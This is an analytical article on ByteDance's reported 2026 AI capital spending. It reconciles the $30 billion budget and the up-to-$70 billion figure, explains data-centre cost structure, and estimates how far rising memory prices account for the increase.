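# ByteDance's 2026 AI capital spending: the reported plans of $30 billion and of up to $70 billion

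## ByteDance and what counts as capital spending

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company based in Beijing. It owns the short-video app TikTok and Douyin, the separate version for mainland China. In May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance would spend more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, that year on infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI), while Bloomberg reported a figure of as much as $70 billion. ByteDance publishes no capital budget, so outsiders can't look up the amount. The amount is also hard to determine because "spending on AI" can mean several things, and accountants count only some of them as capital spending.

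### The company

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in 2012. Its first big product was Toutiao, a news app that uses algorithms to pick stories for each reader. TikTok and Douyin do the same with videos. ByteDance therefore needed many servers well before it had a chatbot. Recommendation, content moderation and advertising on both video apps all rely heavily on machine learning, according to Capacity's *ByteDance signals major AI infrastructure push with $23bn investment plan* (2025).

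ByteDance released its chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023, and it had 330 million users by May 2026. ByteDance also runs Volcano Engine, a cloud business that rents computing to other companies and sells them access to the models behind Doubao. A cloud provider runs large data centres and rents out computing, but analysts use the term more loosely. The market research firm TrendForce includes both ByteDance and Facebook's owner, Meta, in its group of nine cloud providers, although Meta built its data centres mainly for its own apps. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) lists all nine.

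ByteDance needs computing power to train Doubao's models and then to run them whenever somebody asks a question, a step called inference. The industry measures the use of language models in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word, and every token a model reads or writes takes some computing. Training costs depend on how ambitious the next model is, while inference costs grow with the number of users and how much they ask.

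ByteDance is private, so it does not publish the quarterly accounts and spending forecasts that investors expect of a listed company. Public information about its finances comes mostly from people who have seen the numbers and talked to journalists. Three unnamed people supplied the profit figure in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, while The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* drew on a letter to shareholders. Bankers probably also know something about its finances, since ByteDance secured a $29.6 billion loan in September 2026, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

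The spending figures also come from unnamed sources. The Financial Times report of December 2025 and the South China Morning Post report of May 2026 each relied on two unnamed people. That is thin evidence, though not worthless. An insider can describe a document accurately and still not know whether it is the latest version, or what the person who drew it up meant to include.

### Capital spending and the other costs of AI

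Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as servers, chips and data centres. Meta's public accounts illustrate this better than anything available on ByteDance. In its annual results, Meta (2026) reported capex of $72.2 billion for 2025, made up of $69.7 billion in purchases of property and equipment and $2.5 billion in principal payments on finance leases. A finance lease is a rental contract that covers so much of an asset's useful life that accountants treat it as a purchase on credit.

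Capital spending excludes running costs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a cost model of a typical American data centre with one gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) of computing equipment. In the model, servers, network, building and substations are capital costs, while energy, maintenance and labour are operating costs. Annual electricity costs are small compared with the cost of construction. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt site costs about $35 billion to build and about $1.3 billion a year to power, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

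Researchers' pay does not count as capital spending either, even if they work only on AI. Meta recorded $57.4 billion of research and development as an expense in 2025. An "investment" total that included both this and capex would be about 80% higher than capex alone.

Rented computing makes ByteDance's capital spending hard to count. US export controls, which require a licence to sell chips above set performance limits to China and to Chinese companies, restrict what ByteDance can buy. One way around them is to rent data centre space or servers from another company. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) reports that the Financial Times expected ByteDance to do more of this overseas to reach more advanced chips. In an ordinary rental, the owner records the servers as capital spending and the tenant records the rent as an expense. Meta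 likewise lists "third-party cloud spend" among the expenses in its 2026 outlook. Under a finance lease, the servers would instead count as the tenant's capital spending. So two people who know ByteDance's plans well could correctly give quite different totals for the same machines.

Long-term commitments also differ from a single year's capital spending. Large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory by August 2026, including $811 billion from Google, according to Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*. The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*. The two totals don't cover exactly the same companies, but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain.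 A commitment may cover deliveries over several years, and only the part a company pays for in a given year can enter that year's capex. The same caution applies when a company pledges to invest a round sum in a country over five or ten years.

There is also some doubt about which capital spending counts as AI spending. In January 2025, during the AI boom, Meta (2025) still expected most of that year's capex to go to its core business of social apps and advertising, much of which also runs on machine learning. A ByteDance server that ranks Douyin videos could be classified as either AI or core business spending. Accounting rules don't resolve this because they define capex but have no category for "AI capex".

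Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company deducts from its profit each year over the asset's useful life. If a server costs $55,000 and lasts five and a half years, the company pays the full price at the start but deducts only $10,000 from its profit in each full year.

During a fast build-up, depreciation is therefore much smaller than the cash spent. Meta had $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) in 2025, about a quarter of that year's capex. The charge also depends on how long the company expects the equipment to last. Meta lengthened the assumed life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years at the start of 2025, and expected this alone to cut the year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and a return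 on the capital. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment is assumed to last three years, and falls to $7 billion if it is assumed to last seven.

### What an AI data centre budget buys

The most expensive item is the AI chip, a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's AI chips, such as the H200, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which customers can program for many kinds of work. The alternative is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which is designed for one kind of work. Buyers of ASICs may avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, and Bernstein estimated that racks of ASICs would cut the total capital cost of a data centre by about 19%.

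Memory appears in the budget more than once. DRAM holds data while a server's processors use it, and flash memory, also known as NAND, stores data for the longer term. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a faster, stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the AI chip and supplies it with data. Buyers usually pay for HBM as part of the chip's price. Epoch AI estimated that HBM's share of component costs for AI chips from four large American designers rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

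AI chips go into servers, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and storage. Networking equipment connects thousands of these servers so that they can work on one model. The building that houses this equipment also has cooling, transformers and backup generators. The word "power" can mislead because the transformers and generators are capital spending, while the electricity is a running cost.

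Bernstein's November 2025 breakdown, which assumes Nvidia's GB200 systems, gives an idea of the proportions. The last column multiplies each share by Bernstein's total of $35 billion per gigawatt.

| Part of the budget | Share of capital cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (GPUs) | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Mechanical and electrical systems, including cooling and backup power | close to a third | about $11.5 billion |
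| Networking | about 13% | $4.6 billion |
| CPUs | about 3% | $1 billion |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| Everything else, probably the building for the most part | about a tenth | about $4 billion |

Estimates of the total differ. Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion per gigawatt, though the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. The breakdown also describes one kind of data centre rather than a whole company's capex. Chen found that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Those companies also buy other firms' chips, design their own, and build data centres long before they fill them.

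The table is most out of date on memory. Bernstein gave memory makers only 3–4% of the cost. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and NAND at 47% of the large cloud providers' capex for that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put memory at more than 30% of spending on Nvidia systems by the end of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%*. Memory prices rose steeply between Bernstein's estimate and the later ones, but differences in method probably explain some of the gap too. None of these memory shares can be added to the table as an extra row, because they include HBM, which the buyer has already paid for in the price of the AI chip.

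Only a rough split of ByteDance's own spending is known. The plan that the Financial Times reported in December 2025 set aside about 85 billion of 160 billion yuan for AI processors, according to SiliconANGLE. That is 53%, well above Bernstein's 39%. Cheaper construction may be one reason. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding hardware. ByteDance may also put some of its chips in rented buildings, or it may have counted whole servers as "processors".

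### Plans, budgets, ceilings and estimates

Reported figures for future capex also differ in how firm they are. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, later described the 160 billion yuan figure as a "preliminary plan" from late the previous year, and the part for AI processors depended on whether ByteDance could get Nvidia's chips. Retellings can omit this kind of uncertainty. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that ByteDance "has revealed plans", when two unnamed people had described them to a newspaper.

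An approved budget is a sum that management has authorised its teams to spend. The figure of more than 200 billion yuan is the closest to this. Feng's sources spoke of planned capital expenditure, and they knew that ByteDance had allocated a proportionally larger budget to Chinese-made AI chips. This suggests that the company had already divided up the money, but does not prove that the board had approved it.

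The $70 billion that Bloomberg reported on 27 May 2026 was the highest amount that people in the talks had considered, so almost any lower outcome would be consistent with it. Comparing it with a budget as if both were forecasts of the same year's spending is a mistake that is easy to make from the headlines.

Outside analysts estimate capital spending from evidence such as suppliers' orders, component prices and companies' public forecasts. According to Evertiq, TrendForce expected the nine cloud providers it covers to spend a total of more than $886.7 billion in 2026, with the five North American companies accounting for nearly 90%. The rest is the combined spending of ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Analysts can check the North American figures against published quarterly accounts, but they have no such accounts for ByteDance.

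Even a listed company's formal forecast can be well off. Meta told investors in January 2025 that its capex for the year would be $60–65 billion, but it spent $72.2 billion, 11% more than the top of the range. Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, planned to spend a low-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue on capex, as Fortune (2025) reported, but spent only about 10.5%, or 79 billion yuan. It fell short because it had difficulty getting advanced AI chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026). ByteDance has to buy its chips under the same restrictions.

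## The two reported figures for 2026 and how they fit together

The May budget of more than 200 billion yuan and the $70 billion ceiling were reported 18 days apart, and the ceiling is about 2.4 times the budget. Both figures could be right. Most likely, ByteDance had already planned to spend the smaller sum and was discussing an increase, with $70 billion as the most it might spend. A difference in what the two figures cover may explain a few billion dollars of the gap. Much of the evidence comes from the wording of the reports.

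### From December to May

The Financial Times published the first report on 23 December 2025, citing two people familiar with ByteDance's plans. According to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, they said that the company had "preliminarily planned" capital expenditures of 160 billion yuan. investingLive's *ByteDance plans $23bn AI spending push for 2026* (2025) also called the budget preliminary. It said that ByteDance planned to lift its AI investment "sharply", although the December plan was less than 7% above the roughly 150 billion yuan that the company had spent in 2025.

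SiliconANGLE had already reported that ByteDance might spend more than the planned 85 billion yuan on AI processors if the restrictions on Nvidia's chips eased, which could increase the total.

It is unclear whether the 160 billion yuan covered all of ByteDance's capital spending or only the part for AI. EqualOcean wrote of "capital expenditures" for 2026 and "AI infrastructure" for 2025, and compared the two directly. The scope of the 2025 figure is also unclear. The Standard's *ByteDance plans 150 billion yuan capex in 2025 mostly on AI* gave more than 150 billion yuan as the company's total capex for that year, "much of which" would go to AI. By December, about the same sum was being reported as spending on AI infrastructure alone. ByteDance may have spent more in total than it had planned, or journalists and their sources may have used the two terms loosely. The second seems more likely,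 because so many of the company's servers could count as either.

On 9 May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was raising its planned capital expenditure for the year to "more than 200 billion yuan". Its reporters, Coco Feng and Ben Jiang, also got this from two unnamed sources. Feng described the increase as at least 25% over the preliminary plan, which the article called "AI capex". Only one source explained the increase, citing ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. Both sources knew about the 160 billion yuan figure, but this is only weak confirmation of the Financial Times report, because the figure had been public for more than four months by then.

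Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), published on 27 May, opens by describing ByteDance as "considering" an increase in capital spending to "more than double last year's". It then reports that the company "is discussing expenditures of as much as $70 billion this year" on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Bloomberg attributed this to "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many. It also wrote that ByteDance "will underwrite" much of the spending from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. That "will" is firmer than the rest of the opening, and a reader could easily take it to mean that ByteDance had already decided on the spending.

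Two retellings add details. According to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*, Bloomberg reported a range of 400–500 billion yuan ($59–74 billion) and a possible $100 billion in 2027. The newsletter put ByteDance's 2025 spending at about $25 billion. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, an apparently automated summary for investors, repeats the $25 billion and $100 billion and adds that the figures were preliminary and subject to quarterly review. Both retellings seem to draw on Bloomberg's story, so they count as one piece of evidence. The $74 billion top of the range is slightly above Bloomberg's own ceiling, possibly because of rounding.

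### The arithmetic

The reports give figures in both yuan and dollars. Because the yuan rose slightly against the dollar between December and May, the table converts the December figures at about 7 yuan to the dollar and the May figures at about 6.8.

| Figure | First reported | Status | In yuan | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 spending, from the Financial Times | December 2025 | estimate near the end of the year | about 150 billion | about $21.5 billion |
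| 2025 spending, from retellings of Bloomberg | May 2026 | estimate after the end of the year | about 170 billion | about $25 billion |
| December plan for 2026 | 23 December 2025 | preliminary plan | 160 billion | about $23 billion |
| May budget for 2026 | 9 May 2026 | planned spending | more than 200 billion | about $30 billion |
| Range for 2026, from Asia Tech Review | May 2026 | under discussion | 400–500 billion | $59–74 billion |
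| $70 billion ceiling for 2026 | 27 May 2026 | under discussion | about 476 billion | $70 billion |
| Possible spending in 2027 | May 2026 | discussed, with conditions | about 680 billion | $100 billion |

The increase from 160 to 200 billion yuan is 25%. Feng wrote "at least" because the new figure was "more than" 200 billion. In rounded dollars, from $23 billion to $30 billion, the increase appears to be 30%. The extra five points come from the exchange rate and rounding, so yuan are better for comparing ByteDance's plans with each other. The May budget is at least a third higher than the 150 billion yuan of 2025.

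The $70 billion ceiling (about 476 billion yuan) exceeds the May budget by 276 billion yuan, or roughly $40 billion, which is more than the entire budget. Even the bottom of the range in Asia Tech Review is twice the May budget.

Bloomberg's phrase "more than double last year's" implies that the 2025 total was below $35 billion, half the $70 billion ceiling for 2026. The Financial Times figure of 150 billion yuan, about $21.5 billion, meets that condition, but $70 billion would then be 3.3 times as much, and a journalist would normally write "more than triple". A 2025 total of $25 billion fits the phrase better, because the ceiling is then 2.8 times the previous year's spending and the range of $59–74 billion is between 2.4 and 3 times.

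So Bloomberg probably used a higher figure for 2025 than the Financial Times did. The two figures differ by about $3.5 billion, or 16%.

### Whether both figures can be right

One possible explanation for the gap is that the May budget covered only AI, while Bloomberg's figure covered all capital spending. The two estimates for 2025 fit this idea, since the $25 billion could include offices and ordinary servers that the 150 billion yuan left out. But if the wider definition adds 16%, as it would have in 2025, the May budget rises only from $30 billion to about $35 billion, half the $70 billion ceiling. For scope to explain the whole gap, ByteDance would have to spend more on everything else than on AI. Nobody has reported anything like that, and Bloomberg connected the money to AI infrastructure.

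The two figures fit together better if the lower one covers only China and the higher one covers the whole world. According to The Standard, ByteDance planned to spend about half of its 2025 capex abroad. If that split stayed the same in 2026, a May budget for China alone would mean about 400 billion yuan of spending worldwide, which is the bottom of the range in Asia Tech Review.

The match is probably a coincidence. Feng's sources compared the May budget with the December plan, and the Financial Times compared the December plan with the 150 billion yuan of 2025. According to The Standard, the 2025 figure included the half for spending abroad. Unless the definition changed between reports, the May budget is also a worldwide figure.

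Adding overseas projects to the May budget is a doubtful way to explain the higher figure. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* summarises that budget, then mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The three add up to about $56 billion, not far below the bottom of the range. But The Decoder didn't say that the projects came on top of the budget, and a $25 billion project would normally be paid for over several years, so its full cost wouldn't fall within a single year's capex.

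Leased computing is harder to rule out because ByteDance rents so much of it. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ByteDance occupies about 20% of China's data centre capacity and leases most of that from other operators. China has more than 24 gigawatts in total, so ByteDance's share is about 5 gigawatts.

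Ordinary rent for those buildings would not account for the $40 billion gap between the two figures for 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese construction costs comes to about $6 billion per gigawatt without hardware, so all 5 gigawatts would cost about $30 billion to build. A tenant pays only a fraction of a building's cost each year.

Leases that include the servers could explain the $40 billion difference on their own. Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt with Nvidia's systems installed costs about $35 billion, so a finance lease on a little over a gigawatt could add $40 billion if ByteDance counted the full value at the start. The Financial Times' sources did expect ByteDance to lease more data centres overseas. But this explanation is still a guess, though a reasonable one, because it requires Bloomberg's figure to include such leases and the May budget to exclude them, and no one has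 reported either.

Bloomberg gave the figure of up to $70 billion for "this year", but Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, says ByteDance was discussing that amount "between 2026 and 2027". Spread over two years, $70 billion would be $35 billion a year, roughly consistent with the May budget. But $35 billion is only 1.4 times the 2025 total, so "more than double" would be wrong. And if ByteDance was discussing $100 billion for 2027 alone, $70 billion can't be the total for both years. The mistake may come from combining Bloomberg's figures for the two years, or from the automatic translation of the Italian article into English.

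The $70 billion may also have included orders that ByteDance would place in 2026 and pay for later. A person in the talks might not have separated the full value of a multi-year contract from the payments due that year. This would explain the larger figure without any change in the budget. But it is pure inference, and Bloomberg's terms, "capital spending" and "expenditures", suggest payments.

The events that might have led ByteDance to change its plans between 9 and 27 May don't fit those dates very well. The most obvious is access to Nvidia's H200 chips, but on 9 May Beijing had still not allowed Chinese companies to import them, and Bloomberg's opening paragraphs do not mention any change. Another is the custom-chip deal with the American company Qualcomm. According to Asia Tech Review, Qualcomm had announced the deal at the end of April without naming its customer, so people who knew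 the May budget could already have taken it into account.

A sudden jump is also hard to carry out partway through the year. At the pace of the May budget, ByteDance would have spent about $12.5 billion by the end of May. To reach $70 billion, it would then have needed to spend $57.5 billion in seven months, or about $8.2 billion a month instead of $2.5 billion. A company can make payments earlier by putting down deposits on future deliveries, but it can't do much to speed up data centre construction, and chips were hard to get.

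The remaining difference, in status, has the most direct support. Feng's sources described a plan with money already allocated, while Bloomberg's described a discussion. Also, "more than 200 billion yuan" is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" is a maximum, so any total from just over $30 billion to $70 billion would agree with both reports.

The quarterly review that Rallies mentioned would explain how two such different figures could circulate in one month. ByteDance could have had a budget in force while managers argued over the next revision. What the sources knew also fits this explanation, though any inference about them is speculative because neither outlet named them. Feng's sources could describe how ByteDance divided money among chip suppliers and how memory was affecting costs. Bloomberg's sources knew the previous year's profit and had heard about the following year's spending,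 which are matters for senior managers or their bankers.

The two figures may differ in more than how firm they are, because Asia Tech Review reported that the sums under discussion started at 400 billion yuan. If $70 billion were only the upper end of the uncertainty around the May budget, the talks should also have included sums close to 200 billion. If the report is right, ByteDance was discussing whether to double its budget, and would spend the May amount if the talks came to nothing. The evidence is weak, since the 400 billion figure comes from a single newsletter that made mistakes about other parts of the story. But it is the best reason to think that Bloomberg's sources were describing a serious proposal and not just the largest number they had heard.

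A pending proposal to raise the budget explains most of the gap, and Bloomberg's wider definition of capital spending probably explains up to $5 billion of it. Leases could explain much more if Bloomberg's figure includes them, but no one has shown that it does. The May budget is the better guide to what ByteDance had decided to spend in 2026.

### How the figures changed in retelling

*ByteDance Weighs Up to $89 Billion AI Investment* (2026), an apparently machine-written page of stock market commentary from 29 May, gives the figure as "US$89 billion". No known report of ByteDance's plans contains that figure in US dollars.

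The figure was probably in Singapore dollars. 鞭牛士's report on ByteDance's loan, *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026), converts $29.6 billion into 37.6 billion Singapore dollars, a rate of 1.27. At that rate, $70 billion is 88.9 billion Singapore dollars. Somebody probably took the figure from a publication for Singapore readers and dropped the "S" before the dollar sign. The rate is from September and the page from May, so the match is only approximate, but no other explanation fits as well.

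Hong Kong dollar figures could cause a similar mix-up. The Standard converted the 150 billion yuan for 2025 into HK$160.31 billion, which a reader could confuse with the 160 billion yuan in the December plan, which is for a different year.

Other accounts repeated the $70 billion figure but differed on how firm the plan was. Asia Tech Review wrote that ByteDance had "committed" to spending "more than $70 billion", although the spending was reported as under discussion and $70 billion was the maximum. In its next paragraph, the newsletter gave the range of $59–74 billion, most of which is below $70 billion. Rallies used both "planning to spend" and "considering" for the same money.

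Reports also tend to omit the words "up to." 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, first wrote that ByteDance was considering raising its capex to $70 billion, and only later described that figure as a maximum. An aggregator's summary under Haze Fan's byline, *ByteDance Considers Up to $70 Billion in AI Infrastructure Spending for 2025*, wrongly placed the spending in 2025, which was already over, although the passages it quoted from Bloomberg were correct.

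Dina noted that the figures didn't agree and that sources differ on whether $70 billion is a decision or a scenario. But Dina compared the $70 billion with the December plan, which the May budget had replaced almost four months earlier. This makes the ceiling look three times as large as the existing plan, when it is about 2.4 times the May budget. Dina also described the sum as up to $70 billion "a year", while Bloomberg had written only about 2026.

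### The figure since May

Bloomberg repeated the $70 billion figure several times over the summer, always in stories about ByteDance's borrowing. Outlook Business' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Eyes Record $20 Bn Loan for AI Expansion*, which retells Bloomberg's report on the early loan talks, still describes ByteDance as "considering" as much as $70 billion for the year. Bloomberg's wording on 19 August was nearly the same, judging by the Chinese version in 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). A ByteDance spokesperson did not comment. In early September, when banks had agreed to lend $29.6 billion, the Chinese reports again described the capital spending as something ByteDance was considering.

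These passages suggest that Bloomberg had not learned of a decision by September, but they don't establish that the talks went on for more than three months without one. News agencies often reuse background paragraphs, and the passages are similar enough to the May report that Bloomberg may have done so here without asking the original sources again.

The loan doesn't settle the matter either, because its stated purpose is general corporate use. The Information reported that ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 as the company increased its investment in AI. Heavier spending would lower profit, but a server's cost reduces profit over several years, so half a year's profit can't distinguish a $30 billion budget from a $70 billion one.

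At the pace of its May budget, ByteDance would have spent about $20 billion by the end of August. To reach $70 billion, it would then have needed to spend $50 billion in the last four months, or $12.5 billion a month, five times that pace. ByteDance may have been spending faster than budgeted, which would make the jump smaller. But if it was still deciding in September, a 2026 total near $70 billion had become unlikely, unless the figure includes leases or large advance payments. TrendForce's forecast also leaves only about $90 billion for ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together.

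No newer figure for ByteDance's 2026 spending seems to have come out between October and early December. A forecast that was in the news in November is easy to mistake for one. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) describes a September report in which the research firm Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies' capital spending on AI infrastructure to rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). Rhodium had surveyed 13 listed firms, and ByteDance is not listed. At $70 billion, ByteDance alone would spend about half as much as those 13 companies combined.

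The $100 billion for 2027 is less certain than anything reported for 2026. In the August version, ByteDance had discussed raising its capital spending to that level if economic and business conditions stayed good. 丁 repeated the condition in September but described the sum as money for AI, so the 2027 figure now has the same confusion over scope. Spending $100 billion would be a 43% increase if ByteDance spends the full $70 billion in 2026, and would more than triple its spending if it stays at about the level of the May budget.

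## Rising memory prices and how much of the increase they explain

ByteDance's May budget probably grew both because the company planned to buy more computing and because memory prices rose. Feng's source named AI ambitions as well as memory costs, without saying how much each contributed. TechNode's retelling opens with memory costs alone, which makes it sound as if ByteDance was just paying more for the same servers. Market price data is sufficient to estimate how much of the increase higher memory prices could explain.

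### Why memory became expensive

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron account for nearly nine-tenths of the world's DRAM revenue. HBM is made of DRAM, so production capacity used for AI chips' HBM can't be used for ordinary memory. TrendForce expected HBM to keep crowding out other DRAM in 2027, according to *2027記憶體行情分化 DRAM續缺貨、NAND轉寬鬆* (蘇, 2026).

Demand for ordinary DRAM was growing too, partly because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rely more on CPUs. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint found that cloud companies had gone from four AI chips per CPU to two. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that ordinary server memory would earn higher margins in 2026 than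 HBM3e, then a leading type of HBM, so memory makers had little reason to sell either kind cheaply.

Memory makers couldn't quickly increase production. TrendForce (2025) noted that only Samsung and SK hynix had room to expand their production lines, and only slightly, while Micron was waiting for an American factory that would not open before 2027. More investment would therefore add very little supply in 2026. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028.

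TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply would fall only 1–2% short of demand in 2026. But a server can't run without memory, so a cloud company that has already paid for AI chips will accept a very high price for memory to avoid leaving them idle.

Buyers made the shortage worse by buying ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, a lack of CPUs had slowed server assembly and American cloud companies were accumulating unused DRAM, but they kept buying because they expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Many buyers also signed multiyear contracts, which left others to compete for the remaining supply. By October, such contracts were expected to take 70–80% of what Samsung and SK hynix planned to make in 2027, according to 龙, in *阿里、腾讯、字节跳动寻求签署DRAM长期合同，中国云巨头加速锁定芯片供应*. Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements, with customers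 committing up to $32 billion, mostly in cash prepayments.

### Prices since late 2025

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the memory makers, usually every quarter, and TrendForce surveys both sides. The table gives its figures for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). The 2026 changes are forecasts TrendForce made before or during each quarter.

| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM prices | Worldwide DRAM revenue |
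|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +53–58% | about $53 billion |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% (server DRAM about +90%) | about $97 billion |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | $154.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% (server DRAM the same) | $192.6 billion |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | not yet available |

The two most recent revenue totals come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The total for early 2026 is calculated from the next quarter's growth rate. The total for late 2025 is Micron's revenue of $11.98 billion divided by its market share of 22.4%, both from I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

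Together, the three price increases forecast from January to September 2026 would make conventional DRAM about 3.6 times as expensive as in late 2025. DRAM revenue also grew to 3.6 times its earlier level, which is consistent with the forecasts. Counterpoint found that DRAM shipments, measured in bits, grew by only about 4% in the third quarter, so the extra revenue came almost entirely from higher prices.

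Before this shortage, the steepest quarterly price rise had been about 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. TrendForce repeatedly underestimated the increases that followed. In October 2025 it forecast a fourth-quarter rise of 18–23%. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that the forecast had reached 45–50% by late November, but even that was too low. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) then raised the first-quarter forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%. ByteDance's planners could easily have underestimated price increases in December too.

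TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast another steep rise for the spring. The increases slowed only in the summer, and even then prices differed between buyers. Li (2026) reports in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers had signalled increases of more than 30% for server memory in the third quarter, about twice TrendForce's forecast. TrendForce expected the increases to fall mainly on buyers without long-term contracts and on extra orders outside those contracts. By the fourth quarter, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume customers bought.

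Flash memory prices rose in a similar way. In August, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by about 270% in 2026 and prices of data-centre solid-state drives by 235%. Further increases should be smaller, except for HBM, whose price could rise by 70–140% in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices will rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and by 0–5% in each of the last two quarters.

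### Separating price from volume

Suppose that memory makes up a share *s* of the original budget, that its price is multiplied by *p*, and that all other prices stay the same. The same hardware then costs

**1 + *s*(*p* − 1)**

times as much as before. If memory accounts for 20 of every 100 yuan and its price triples, the memory costs 60 yuan, the rest still costs 80, and the total is 140. The budget has to grow by 40% to buy exactly the same servers.

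The table shows the same calculation for other values. Its last two columns give the price multiple that would explain all of the 25% rise to the May budget, and the multiple that would explain all of the roughly threefold rise from 160 billion yuan to the $70 billion ceiling.

| Memory's share (*s*) | Price × 1.5 | Price × 2 | Price × 3 | Price × 4 | *p* needed for +25% | *p* needed for $70 billion |
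|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.5% | +5% | +10% | +15% | 6 | 41 |
| 10% | +5% | +10% | +20% | +30% | 3.5 | 21 |
| 20% | +10% | +20% | +40% | +60% | 2.25 | 11 |
| 30% | +15% | +30% | +60% | +90% | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| 50% | +25% | +50% | +100% | +150% | 1.5 | 5 |

ByteDance's own *s*, memory's share of spending at the old prices, is not public, so it has to be inferred from estimates for other companies. TrendForce puts memory's share at 47% for the large cloud providers, but at 2026 prices. The quarterly forecasts imply that server DRAM costs about three times as much on average in 2026 as in late 2025. At the old prices, the $47 of memory in every $100 of spending would therefore cost about $16, while the other $53 would stay the same. Memory would then be $16 of a $69 total, which makes *s* about 23%.

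Even this is probably too high. TrendForce also expects memory's share to reach 68% in 2027, when it expected total capex to grow by another 50%. The cloud providers would then spend about $940 billion on memory. Gartner (2026) forecasts worldwide memory revenue of $1,075.5 billion for that year, so these few companies would be buying almost 90% of the world's memory, leaving little for phones, PCs and everyone else's servers. The 47% share for 2026 is more believable, since it implies that they buy about half of the world's memory.

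SemiAnalysis's lower figure of just over 30% for the end of 2026 comes to about 10% at the old prices, so a reasonable range for *s* is 10–23%.

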